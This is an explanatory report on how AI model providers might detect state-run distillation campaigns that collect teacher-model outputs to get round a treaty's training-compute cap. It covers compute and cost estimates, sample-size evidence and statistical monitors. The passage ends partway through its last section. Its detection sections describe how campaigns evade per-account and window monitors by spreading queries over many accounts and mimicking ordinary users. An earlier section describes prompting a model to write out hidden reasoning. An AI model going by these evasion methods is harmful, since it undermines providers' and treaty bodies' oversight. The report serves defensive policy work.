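# Detecting State-Scale Distillation Through Query Monitoring at AI Model Providers

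## Distillation and the job a treaty would give to model providers

In distillation, developers train one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their best models through apps and through programming interfaces (APIs), to which a customer's software can automatically send thousands of requests. A customer can therefore collect a teacher's outputs in bulk without having a copy of the model itself.

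Since 2023, several research groups have drafted treaties under which states would promise not to train AI models with more than a fixed amount of computing. A state that had signed could still use distillation, sending requests to models in other countries and training a student model on the replies, and end up with abilities it had promised not to build. The companies that sell access to these models (providers, from here on) can see those requests, so they are candidates to serve as a monitoring layer that would look for coordinated collection efforts, or campaigns, in the traffic and report them.

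### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. It reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. Training consists of showing the model a text, checking how much probability it gave to each token that actually followed, and adjusting the parameters so that it gives more next time. For a request *x* and an answer *y* of *T* tokens, the procedure lowers this quantity:

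$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$

Nothing in the formula depends on who wrote *y*. If a person wrote it, engineers call the procedure fine-tuning on human data; if a stronger model wrote it, they call it distillation. (A developer who holds both models can go further and match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. An outside customer usually gets just the text.)

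Final answers are the simplest to collect. The collector sends a long list of questions, stores the replies and trains the student model to reproduce them. Reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer, are more useful for hard problems because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the conclusion. Many American developers hide the traces for this reason, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Collectors still try to extract them. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, describes how one group of accounts asked the company's Claude model to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step.

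A student model can also learn from a teacher's grades without imitating its text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A short program can score a sum, but judging whether a translation of a whole codebase into another programming language kept every feature takes a capable judge, and CNAS describes developers using a stronger outside model for this. The teacher's reply may be a single number, so a monitor that counted only outgoing text would register very little. The same is true when the teacher sorts good training data from bad, another use CNAS lists.

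Distillation is ordinary practice. Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. CNAS cites several legitimate uses. Black Forest Labs distilled its premium image generator in this way, OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation in building its open model Olmo 3. CNAS calls distillation "adversarial" when it is done through unauthorised access for the benefit of a foreign adversary.

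A treaty would need a different test from providers' own rules, because a government ministry might evade its cap while paying for access under its own name and breaking none of those rules. A start-up that gave false billing details might also break several of them without any connection to a state.

### Distillation under a cap on training compute

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Runs above 10^22 would need advance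 approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and runs below that would be unrestricted. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the same figures.

A student's training run can fit under the lowest of these lines. Suppose a state takes an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, with 70 billion parameters, and trains it on 6.4 billion tokens of a teacher's output. That token count is the estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which CNAS cites, for the entire fine-tuning set of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese reasoning model. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token, which gives

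6 × (7 × 10^10) × (6.4 × 10^9) ≈ 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about a quarter of the level at which inspectors would take an interest. On 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, the run would take about two days at the speed they assume. DeepSeek-R1 as a whole took around 4 × 10^24 FLOP by their figures, some 1,500 times as much.

This estimate somewhat understates the computing a cheater would need, because it counts one pass through the data and no failed attempts. Reinforcement learning with a teacher as judge would take more computing, since the student has to write out all its attempts itself. How much ability a student would gain from 6.4 billion tokens is a separate question, which depends on the training experiments. But the reason for the gap is fairly solid. The student's total leaves out what the teacher's developer spent on the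 expensive part and what the open-weight model's developer spent on the starting point. It also leaves out the computing used to write the answers, which happens on the provider's chips. CNAS makes the same point about export controls, that collecting outputs from American servers frees Chinese developers' scarce computing for other uses.

The rest of the draft would only partly catch distillation. Above 10^22 FLOP, a state would have to hand over all its training data and code and use only techniques from an approved list, so inspectors could find another model's answers in the data if they recognised them. Below that threshold, neither requirement applies. The agreement also deliberately lets companies keep running existing models for customers, and that is what inspectors would see at the data centre of a provider whose model was being distilled.

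Limiting bandwidth, one of the more promising ways to tell training from ordinary use, doesn't help with distillation either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI report, suggests throttling the connections into and out of groups of chips, leaving enough capacity for text but too little for the heavy traffic of distributed training. Distillation data is text, so it would still get through.

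Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) offers a fix that is simpler in theory. It counts a distilled model's training compute as its own plus that of the larger model that supplied its data. Under this rule, the student in the example would inherit its teacher's entire total, so distillation would not help a developer stay under a compute cap. But applying the rule requires knowing which teacher the student had. The student's developer won't volunteer this, and counting the student's own chip-hours doesn't reveal it. The provider that served the teacher's answers might have this information.

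### What the monitoring layer would have to do

To do the job a treaty would give it, a provider would have to notice that a distillation campaign is under way, identify who is behind it, and report it to a body able to act. A provider that detects campaigns well could still fail to identify who is behind them or to report them.

Providers can look for distillation in their exchanges, each of which is a request and its reply. A single request is seldom suspicious. Anthropic published an approximation of one prompt it had seen, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The text is therefore useful mostly in combination with volume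 and timing. In one case Anthropic saw synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods across accounts, which suggested that a single operator was dividing its requests among them.

Providers use other records to work out who is responsible. A provider can usually see an account's email and billing address, payment method and age, and the network address of each request. It can compare the network address with the country the customer claimed, and check the account's behavior over months, such as whether it switched to each new model on release. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns it reported in February 2026 to three Chinese laboratories through network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, with corroboration from other companies in some cases. This is Anthropic's own account of firms that compete with it. A treaty would also require linking a laboratory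 to the state that directed it, and billing records are poor evidence of that link.

These records are also incomplete. Requests made to Claude through Amazon's cloud service go to Amazon rather than Anthropic, and CNAS quotes Amazon's commitment not to share customers' inputs and outputs with the model's maker. A treaty's definition of "provider" would therefore have to include cloud platforms. Resellers who pool accounts can replace the customer's identity and network address with their own, but CNAS notes that they cannot hide the prompt, because the model has to process it.

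Reporting is the least developed of the three tasks. Anthropic says it voluntarily shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". American firms that want to pool such signals face legal uncertainty under antitrust law and the Stored Communications Act, which limits what they may disclose about customers. CNAS wants official guidance to clarify how both laws apply.

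No international body exists to receive the reports. The draft by Scher and colleagues would create one, with a division to collect information from member states and the power to order short-notice inspections of suspect sites. These inspections would need the agreement of every member of the body's executive council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, so a report from an American provider about a Chinese state programme could lead to an inspection in China only if China consented.

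Two rates describe how well a monitor detects distillation campaigns. The detection rate is the share of real campaigns that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless accounts or periods of traffic that it flags. Because campaigns are rare, the false alarm rate matters more than people expect.

A hypothetical provider has 100,000 business accounts, 10 of which are running state campaigns (one account each, for simplicity). A monitor with a 90% detection rate flags 9 of the 10. If its false alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless accounts, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts is part of a real campaign. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one harmless account in 11,000, with the detection rate still at 90%. In practice, lowering the false alarm rate tends to make a monitor miss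 more real campaigns.

A company can tolerate a thousand false flags because its staff can investigate them and apologise, but a treaty body can tolerate fewer. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 surprise inspections a year in any one country, and each mistaken inspection would presumably make the next harder to get.

### What the published proposals say

No treaty that caps AI training exists today. Scher and colleagues, who have proposed one, acknowledge that the political will for it is missing. The literature is a small set of draft treaties and verification studies, nearly all of it about chips.

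*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on models above a set amount of computing, borrowing from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examined ten methods of detecting two violations, unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. A state that distils below the threshold on a small cluster commits neither violation.

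Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives the best overview of the current state of the field and sorts the measures in eight proposals into categories. The proposals include the MIRI work, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative by Harack and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The Oxford report and the Baker paper both rely on inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measuring devices on and around the chips. The bibliography also lists a 2024 study of controls built into hardware from RAND, the American research institute.

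None of the categories covers distillation or the logs of companies that sell access to models. The nearest is a know-your-customer rule, included in two of the eight proposals, which requires companies that rent out computing to verify their customers' identities. A state that buys model outputs rents no chips, so the rule would not apply to it. The omission is partly due to the survey's scope, since Koopmanschap and Barten studied agreements that work through hardware, and their broad categories could obscure a paragraph on the subject. But distillation does not appear in the fifteen articles of the MIRI draft either.

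In their commentary, part of the MIRI work, Scher and colleagues suggest possibly barring countries outside the agreement from using members' models through APIs. Providers would have to enforce the ban, so they would need to know where their customers really are. The ban would not address cheating by members.

The other passage is in Scher and Thiergart, who discuss a classifier, trusted by all sides, that would screen a model's inputs and outputs and pass anything it flags to a multinational committee. This resembles provider monitoring that reports to an international body. But they compare the classifier to companies' existing misuse filters, which look for requests that are harmful in themselves, and most requests in a distillation campaign are individually harmless. To detect a campaign, the classifier would have to judge accounts and groups of accounts over weeks, which is a different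 and more intrusive design.

Koopmanschap and Barten also provide the basis for what may be the best argument for trying, although they don't make it themselves. Of the problems they examine, finding hidden computing facilities becomes unworkable first as the amount of computing needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites can usually identify a site with 10,000 H100s by its cooling plant, but a site with 100 fits inside an ordinary 12-metre shipping container. The student in the example above needed 16 chips for two days, and no method in their survey would reliably detect that from outside. But to get the training data, the same state would have had to send a great many requests to someone else's servers.

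## How many teacher outputs a student model needs

Distillation can take anywhere from a thousand requests to tens of millions, depending on what the student has to learn and how capable it already is. Most of the evidence comes from open research groups, which publish how many teacher outputs they used, which model they started from and how it scored before and after. They worked with fairly small models, mostly on exam questions in mathematics, code and science. Their figures give useful order-of-magnitude estimates but are less useful for predicting what a well-funded state would achieve.

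### One narrow skill

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a student model on 1,000 examples, totaling 4.7 million tokens. Each example was a hard question, usually mathematical, with the reasoning trace and answer that Google's Gemini produced for it. The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, too few to be monitored under the MIRI draft.

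The student then scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem contest for strong American high-school students, up from 26.7% before training. Its score rose to 56.7% when the researchers made it continue reasoning each time it would have stopped. Training and this method together raised its score from 84.0% to 93.0% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 49.0% to 59.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

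More examples hardly helped. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 examples in their pool, the model scored 53.3% on the AIME and nearly the same as before on the other two tests. The gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is a single AIME problem, too small to show a real improvement. Training on a thousand examples picked at random gave a lower AIME score, 36.7%.

A week after publishing, they replaced Gemini's answers to the same 1,000 questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The new student scored 95.4% on MATH500, 63.6% on GPQA Diamond and 50.0% on the 2025 AIME. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student learned from about 800,000 R1 outputs, 800 times as many, but did no better on these exams, scoring 94.3%, 62.1% and 49.6%.

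The figure of 1,000 understates how many requests the providers received. To find the best 1,000 questions, the team first sent 59,029 to Gemini. It also had Anthropic's Claude grade two smaller models' attempts at about 51,600 of them. Together, these steps took over 160,000 requests. Anyone who has the finished list of questions can skip this search and needs only 1,000 requests, as the R1 version showed.

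A larger set of ordinary answers can achieve less. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, a third of them to mathematics problems, and it scored 67.8% on MATH500. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports 70.8% for the same model with no distillation. The two test set-ups may differ, but the 10,000 answers seem to have taught the student no mathematics. When Jiang removed the reasoning from the training answers, the score fell to 31.4%, probably because the student learned to answer without working anything out, though its coding didn't suffer.

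Reasoning traces therefore matter a lot for mathematics, and they are harder to get than they were. Gemini showed its traces to customers when Muennighoff and colleagues collected theirs. Google soon hid them, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, noted in February 2026 in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

### A broad range of skills

DeepSeek used its 800,000 outputs to train several student models, including Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion, according to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The company reported that these students outperformed the small models it had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

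Guha and colleagues used a larger set of 1.2 million outputs, with 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. Their student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, raised its average score on 12 tests from 24.0 to 55.3. DeepSeek's student of the same size averaged 42.9. Guha's project had released three earlier sets, so comparing its 7-billion-parameter students gives a rough picture of how scores change with the number of outputs.

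| Training set | Teacher outputs | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3 | 31.8 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3 | 44.1 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7 | 47.0 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0 | 53.7 |

The last step added a fifth more data and raised the AIME score by 8 points, but it also used better questions and a better choice of teacher, which must account for most of the gain. Guha and colleagues also varied the dataset size from 316 to 31,600 examples with the recipe fixed, and scores rose steadily. This seems to contradict the *s1* result. The most likely explanation is the student's size, since a model with 7 billion parameters has less to build on than one with 32 billion and needs more examples.

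The collection method also leaves a pattern in the requests. Guha and colleagues asked the teacher each question 16 times, so the 1.2 million outputs answer only about 75,000 different questions. They chose the mathematics questions by having one of OpenAI's small models answer 3 million candidates and keeping those with the longest replies. As a result, OpenAI received more requests than the teacher did.

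None of these students learned to work as an agent, carrying out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. *OpenThoughts*' 7-billion-parameter student averaged 0.6% on a set of agent benchmarks in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), and DeepSeek's averaged 0.5%. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model of similar size trained on agent tasks, averaged 26.0%. Skill at one kind of agent task also does not guarantee skill at others. SWE-agent-LM-7B scored 15% to 16% on two software-engineering tests and no more than about 3% on any other test.

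A developer who wants a broad range of skills therefore has to collect outputs for each one, and agent tasks produce far more text per exchange than maths problems. Lambert gives the best public reference point. The example answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and he considers ten times that amount very reasonable. At 5,000 tokens per output, these amounts equal 4 million and 40 million outputs.

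### Grading answers and writing tasks

A state could also use the teacher as a judge in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did something similar with its own earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), V3 compared each pair of candidate answers four times, and the company kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better. It then trained its own grader on those verdicts and used it to score how helpful R1's answers were during reinforcement learning. An outside teacher in V3's place would have answered at least 264,000 requests with short verdicts and would have received no further requests.

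Consulting the teacher on every attempt would take far more outputs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned by reinforcement learning alone, for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each. A teacher grading during training would have had to read all 5.3 million attempts. DeepSeek instead used fixed rules, such as comparing the final answer with the known one. It avoided model judges for reasoning problems because a student in a long training run learns to exploit the judge's mistakes.

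Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), also doubts that anyone uses the strongest models as live graders, a practice he calls messy and unaffordable. Anthropic reported grading traffic from DeepSeek, but Lambert thinks the samples were few and probably used to start an internal grader or run a small experiment, which would match the cheaper of the two designs.

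Teachers can also write the tasks. In the OpenThoughts experiments, students trained on mathematics questions written by a language model scored 58.8 on mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 for students trained on human-written questions. Lambert says good tasks are now often the hardest thing to get, especially those that come with an environment for later reinforcement learning. A student can attempt the same task many times, so each request for a task can provide a lot of training.

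### The ceiling that pretraining sets

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that 1,000 examples can have such a large effect because they activate a reasoning ability the student already has from pretraining. Most of a model's training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict trillions of tokens of general text that contain a great deal of reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, distillation on this scale could draw out abilities the student gained in pretraining but add few new ones. The 4.7 million tokens in their set amount to well under a millionth of the student's pretraining text.

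The scores fit this reasonably well. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, which tests specialist knowledge, Guha and colleagues' student scored 12.7% before training and 10.2% after 1.2 million outputs, although its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 8.0% to 53.3%. Larger students also scored higher on GPQA Diamond, which needs scientific knowledge, after training on the same 800,000 R1 outputs. The 14-billion-parameter student scored 59.1%, the 32-billion one 62.1% and the 70-billion one 65.2%, compared with 71.5% for R1 itself.

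A state under a cap would usually start from the best open-weight model it could download, since the treaty would stop it pretraining a better one. It could try to overcome that model's limits by collecting enough teacher text to pretrain on. But collecting a trillion tokens would take 200 million exchanges of 5,000 tokens each. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that text would take 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about four times what the MIRI draft allows for further training of an existing model.

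CNAS gives a reason to think the ceiling can move anyway. A student that has learned from good examples solves more problems during reinforcement learning and so learns more from it, and developers can use the gains in the next round of pretraining. But each round needs computing power, which the cap would limit.

### What the outputs would cost

If a campaign collected 13 million exchanges, about the most that Anthropic attributed to one company in February 2026, and each reply were 5,000 tokens long, it would collect 65 billion output tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, that would cost $1.3 million. The sets above would cost much less at the same price.

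| Set of outputs | Tokens | Cost at $20 per million |
|---|---|---|
| The final 1,000 examples in *s1* | 4.7 million | $94 |
| The 59,000 from which the team chose them | about 210 million | $4,250 |
| 800,000 outputs of 8,000 tokens each | 6.4 billion | $128,000 |
| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion | $400,000 |
| 13 million exchanges of 5,000 tokens | 65 billion | $1.3 million |

(The third row spreads Epoch AI's estimate for R1's fine-tuning data over the 800,000 examples, assuming that it describes the same set.)

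The length of the replies is the weakest assumption. Lambert supposes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, so the 13 million exchanges would cost $2.6 million to $6.5 million. If the teacher were instead grading answers with verdicts of 100 tokens, the output would cost $26,000. The input would cost another $260,000, assuming 5,000 tokens per request and an input price a fifth of the output price. Resellers' prices may differ from list prices, and engineers' time is extra, but none of these sums would deter a state.

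Under a treaty, computing would be a tighter limit than money. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on one pass through about 24 billion tokens, or 4.8 million outputs of 5,000 tokens, takes 10^22 FLOP, the MIRI draft's threshold for requiring approval. A set the size of Olmo 3's falls just under the threshold, while all 65 billion tokens from the example would take 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP and need approval. The state could choose a smaller student, which needs less computing per token but has a lower maximum capability.

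### How much of Chinese progress distillation explains

The only large-scale evidence about what distillation achieves in practice comes from China, and people interpret it very differently. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote that Chinese companies' distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", CyberScoop reported. The agencies named six companies and said that billions of tokens had been extracted since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). A few billion tokens wouldn't support that claim by themselves, since Olmo 3's fine-tuning set alone held 20 billion. Lambert's estimate for two of the companies is 150 to 400 billion.

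CNAS agrees with the agencies, mostly by inference. It reasons that companies in a highly competitive market wouldn't pay for these campaigns if they got nothing back. A researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese AI companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and China's industry for buying expert-written training data is underdeveloped, which would leave a gap for distillation to fill. CNAS says nobody has settled the matter by experiment because that would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the model or the data.

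Others who worry about distillation are more cautious about how much it has helped. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling distillation part of the reason for Chinese models' rapid progress. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* (2026), want sanctions on the companies but concede that how much ability was transferred is "unclear and disputed". In July, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

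Most of the sceptics are people who train models. Lambert judged in February that the 150,000 exchanges Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have a negligible effect. He thought the volumes from Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he still didn't consider distillation crucial. Research teams often find that training on a teacher's outputs makes the student worse, and it takes skill to get an improvement from them. By August he thought distillation was becoming less important. He still considered it useful for getting a model started in a field where American laboratories were far ahead, such as research physics, but thought a long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning had to follow. According to Lambert, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Z.AI's GLM-5 both go through several kinds of reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

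In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) argues that distilled data gets a student to the point where it solves some problems, and that reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts produces the remaining gains. His main evidence is R1-Zero, which went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME with no examples from a teacher. He works at Zyphra, which distils other models, so he has a stake in how people regard the practice. Interconnected's *why do some chinese ai labs distill* similarly argues, on business grounds, that losing access to teacher models would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories more than the big technology companies.

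The sceptics' training argument seems the stronger one for large developers today. Reinforcement learning at scale needs the student's own attempts, and no provider's API can supply those. But the argument assumes plenty of computing, which a state under a cap wouldn't have. If a 70-billion-parameter student repeated R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts at 5,000 tokens each, generating and training on them would take about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is already over the approval line. DeepSeek also got better results from small models by distilling them than by training them directly with reinforcement learning. So distillation could matter more to a state cheating on a treaty than it does to Chinese companies now.

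### What a monitor could notice

Over 90 days, 13 million exchanges is about 144,000 a day, and a provider would find that much traffic from one customer hard to overlook. Over the same period, the 800,000 outputs behind DeepSeek's students come to 8,900 a day, about what a busy retailer's support chatbot might send, and the 59,000 behind *s1* come to 650. A collector with a finished list of 1,000 questions would be done in an afternoon, and no volume threshold could detect that.

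Query volume is therefore most likely to reveal broad collection, especially of agent work. The number of outputs needed to teach a narrow skill falls within ordinary use, and that skill may be the one the treaty was meant to control. The pretraining ceiling reduces this risk somewhat, because a thousand examples can probably only bring out an ability that the open-weight model nearly had. If that ability is dangerous, the open-weight model is itself a problem for the treaty, and providers cannot solve it by monitoring queries.

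Grading falls between the two. A few hundred thousand short verdicts come to about 3,000 requests a day, and a provider would learn more from the number of requests and the amount of input text than from the length of the replies. A provider might also see only one stage of the work. *s1* used Gemini as its teacher and Claude as its grader, so neither Google nor Anthropic had the whole project in its logs.

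## Detecting a distributed campaign from its queries alone

Early detectors of model copying judged one account at a time. PRADA (Juuti and colleagues, 2019), built to protect image classifiers, measures the distance from each new query to the nearest earlier query from the same account. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, which the artificial queries used for copying tend to distort. SEAT (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) counts pairs of very similar queries within an account. Both worked well on images. Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA caught every attack with no false alarms, and SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of harmless accounts.

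PRADA and SEAT did badly on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) tested both in their original form on queries to language models. PRADA flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, which is no better than chance. SEAT flagged 14.3% of harmless users and 15.0% of attackers.

Better measurements might fix that, but a campaign that uses many accounts is a more fundamental problem for any detector of this kind. The evidence against an account grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries it sends, so splitting a campaign evenly over 100 accounts leaves about a tenth as much evidence against each one as there would be against a single account. If the provider lowers its threshold to compensate, it starts flagging ordinary customers. In SEAT's own evaluation, attackers needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts to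 evade it, which only hinders an attacker who is short of accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested a campaign spread over 50 accounts, each sending no more queries than a typical user, and per-account monitors caught it in at most 1% of weeks.

### Comparing a window of traffic with the past

Liu and colleagues test windows of traffic instead of judging accounts. A window can come from one customer or from all of them, and the test checks whether its mix of queries differs from the provider's normal mix.

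A sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a list of numbers, converts each query into a point in space, so that queries about similar things land near each other. The provider collects a window of 1,500 queries and draws another 1,500 at random from past traffic that it believes to be harmless. It then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how far apart two clouds of points are:

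$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{avg}\, k(x, x') + \text{avg}\, k(y, y') - 2\, \text{avg}\, k(x, y)$

Here *x* and *x′* are two different queries from the new window, *y* and *y′* are two past queries, and *k* measures similarity, equalling 1 for identical points and falling towards 0 with distance. If the new and past queries have the same mix, a new query resembles past queries about as much as it resembles other new ones, and the terms cancel. If part of the window concentrates on one subject, its queries resemble each other more than they resemble past queries, and the overall score rises. The provider repeats the comparison with 20 batches of past queries and averages the results.

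The provider can set the threshold without examples of attacks, by comparing the two batches in each of 1,000 harmless pairs and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting scores. Any window that scores higher raises an alarm.

Liu and colleagues tried this on 14 pairings of harmless queries with queries from four published copying methods. Those methods asked medical questions, used reading-comprehension prompts or drew on Wikipedia text. The test flagged 0.3% of harmless windows. It caught 59.0% of cases when attackers sent 5% of the queries in a window, 93.7% when they sent 10%, and all cases from 25% upwards. The closest competing method, which scores how unusual each query is individually and averages the scores, caught 70.5% of cases at the 5% share but also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows.

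On five of the pairings, enlarging the window from 100 to 1,500 queries raised detection at the 5% share from 1.2% to 74.4%, because the number of attacking queries per window rose from five to 75.

Five per cent is also a large share of traffic. Even the 13-million-exchange campaign in the earlier example, which sent 144,000 requests a day, would reach it only at a provider that answers fewer than 3 million a day. The largest providers presumably answer many times that. They could use bigger windows to detect smaller shares, but this would also make the test more sensitive to harmless changes in what people ask.

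### Why 0.3% became 11.6%

Khilar ran an MMD test of the same design on WildChat, a public log of real ChatGPT conversations. The target false alarm rate was 1%, but the actual rate was 11.6%. Two differences between the experiments explain most of the gap.

Liu and colleagues took their harmless test windows from the same fixed datasets as their harmless reference, setting aside 20% of the queries for testing, so nothing changed between calibration and test. Khilar's windows were whole weeks of real traffic, in which the subjects and the number of active users kept shifting. Thresholds that Khilar set once, on early weeks, flagged 12% of later harmless weeks. Liu and colleagues warn about this drift and recommend recalibrating on recent traffic, but when Khilar recalibrated on the eight preceding weeks, the MMD test still flagged 11.6% of harmless weeks.

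The two studies also calculated their scores differently. Liu and colleagues set their threshold from single comparisons between harmless batches, but scored each test window by averaging over 20 batches. Averaging removes much of the random noise, so harmless windows fall well below the threshold. When they used just one reference batch, the false alarm rate was 5.3%, about what a 95th-percentile threshold should give. A cautious threshold is reasonable, but Khilar had no such margin to absorb the drift, having scored past and new weeks in the same way.

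### The most coordinated group of ordinary users

Ordinary users also send coordinated queries. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. A monitor that looks for coordinated accounts will therefore find some among ordinary users every week. Khilar's central claim is that a campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users.

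Suppose the monitor scores every group of accounts by how unusual its joint traffic is, and the provider records the highest score in each harmless week. For a false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold must be the level that this highest score exceeds in one harmless week out of 100. Khilar calls this level the benign-coordination barrier. It depends only on harmless traffic, so a provider could measure it without having seen a campaign.

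Detection is hardest when a harmless group behaves exactly as the campaign does. Suppose such a group appears in a fraction π of weeks. The monitor can't tell those weeks from weeks with the campaign, so it fires equally often on both. If its false alarm rate over all weeks is at most α, it can fire on at most α/π of the weeks with the harmless group, and so on at most the same fraction of weeks with the campaign. With a false alarm rate of 1% and such a group in one week out of five, no monitor can detect the campaign in more than 5% of the weeks when it is present. This limit may apply to campaigns that pass on real customers' requests, although Khilar did not simulate any.

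Most campaigns will differ from ordinary users at least a little, and then the provider can gather evidence over time. The best possible test needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where *D* is the relative entropy between weeks with the campaign and weeks without it, or roughly the amount of evidence that one week of traffic supplies. For a 1% false alarm rate, ln(1/α) is 4.6. If each week supplies 0.5 units of evidence, the provider needs about nine weeks. If the campaign looks more ordinary and supplies half as much, the provider needs 18. Resembling ordinary users therefore gains a campaign time, but it doesn't hide it for good unless the resemblance is perfect.

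A provider can't compute *D* directly because it doesn't know what the campaign looks like. Khilar recommends a substitute that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. With the amount of history in these experiments, one week could add at most about 2.24 units of evidence, so even a blatant campaign would take three weeks to reach the alarm threshold of 4.6.

The same reasoning limits how much a campaign can collect before the evidence builds up. Let *p* be the share of ordinary queries that would be useful to the campaign. Khilar measured 1.48% in the chat logs, counting maths questions as useful. If a campaign sends *n* queries and a share *c* of them is useful, each query supplies evidence of about (c − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). Keeping the total below ln(1/α) means that the surplus of useful queries, beyond those that ordinary users would have sent anyway, can't exceed

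$m \approx \sqrt{2p(1-p)\, n \ln(1/\alpha)}$

Khilar's campaigns sent 1,640 queries a week, or 19,680 over twelve weeks. For that total, the formula gives a surplus of about 51. The surplus grows with the square root of traffic, so four times the traffic would only double it.

The bound understates what a campaign could get past a real monitor, because it assumes an ideal one that already knows which accounts to watch. It also leaves out the useful queries that an ordinary mix contains, about 291 over the same twelve weeks. By the same formula, a campaign could send 1,000 useful queries, the size of the final *s1* training set, within about 61,000 requests in total, which a state could easily pay for. The quality of the questions is a more serious obstacle, because few people ask a chatbot the kind of hard problem that went into *s1*.

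If the monitor can see what kind of user each account resembles but not which accounts belong to the campaign, the bound applies to the number of accounts. Khilar estimates that, among 100,000 accounts, about 14 could pass as maths-heavy users for twelve weeks. The number is small because such users make up only 0.25% of the accounts in the chat logs.

### A monitor that looks for accounts moving together

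Khilar also built a monitor based on this theory. Each week, for every account that sent at least ten queries, it condenses the queries into a fingerprint of the subjects the account keeps returning to. It then subtracts what would be expected from the previous four weeks of traffic, so interest in a popular subject does not count.

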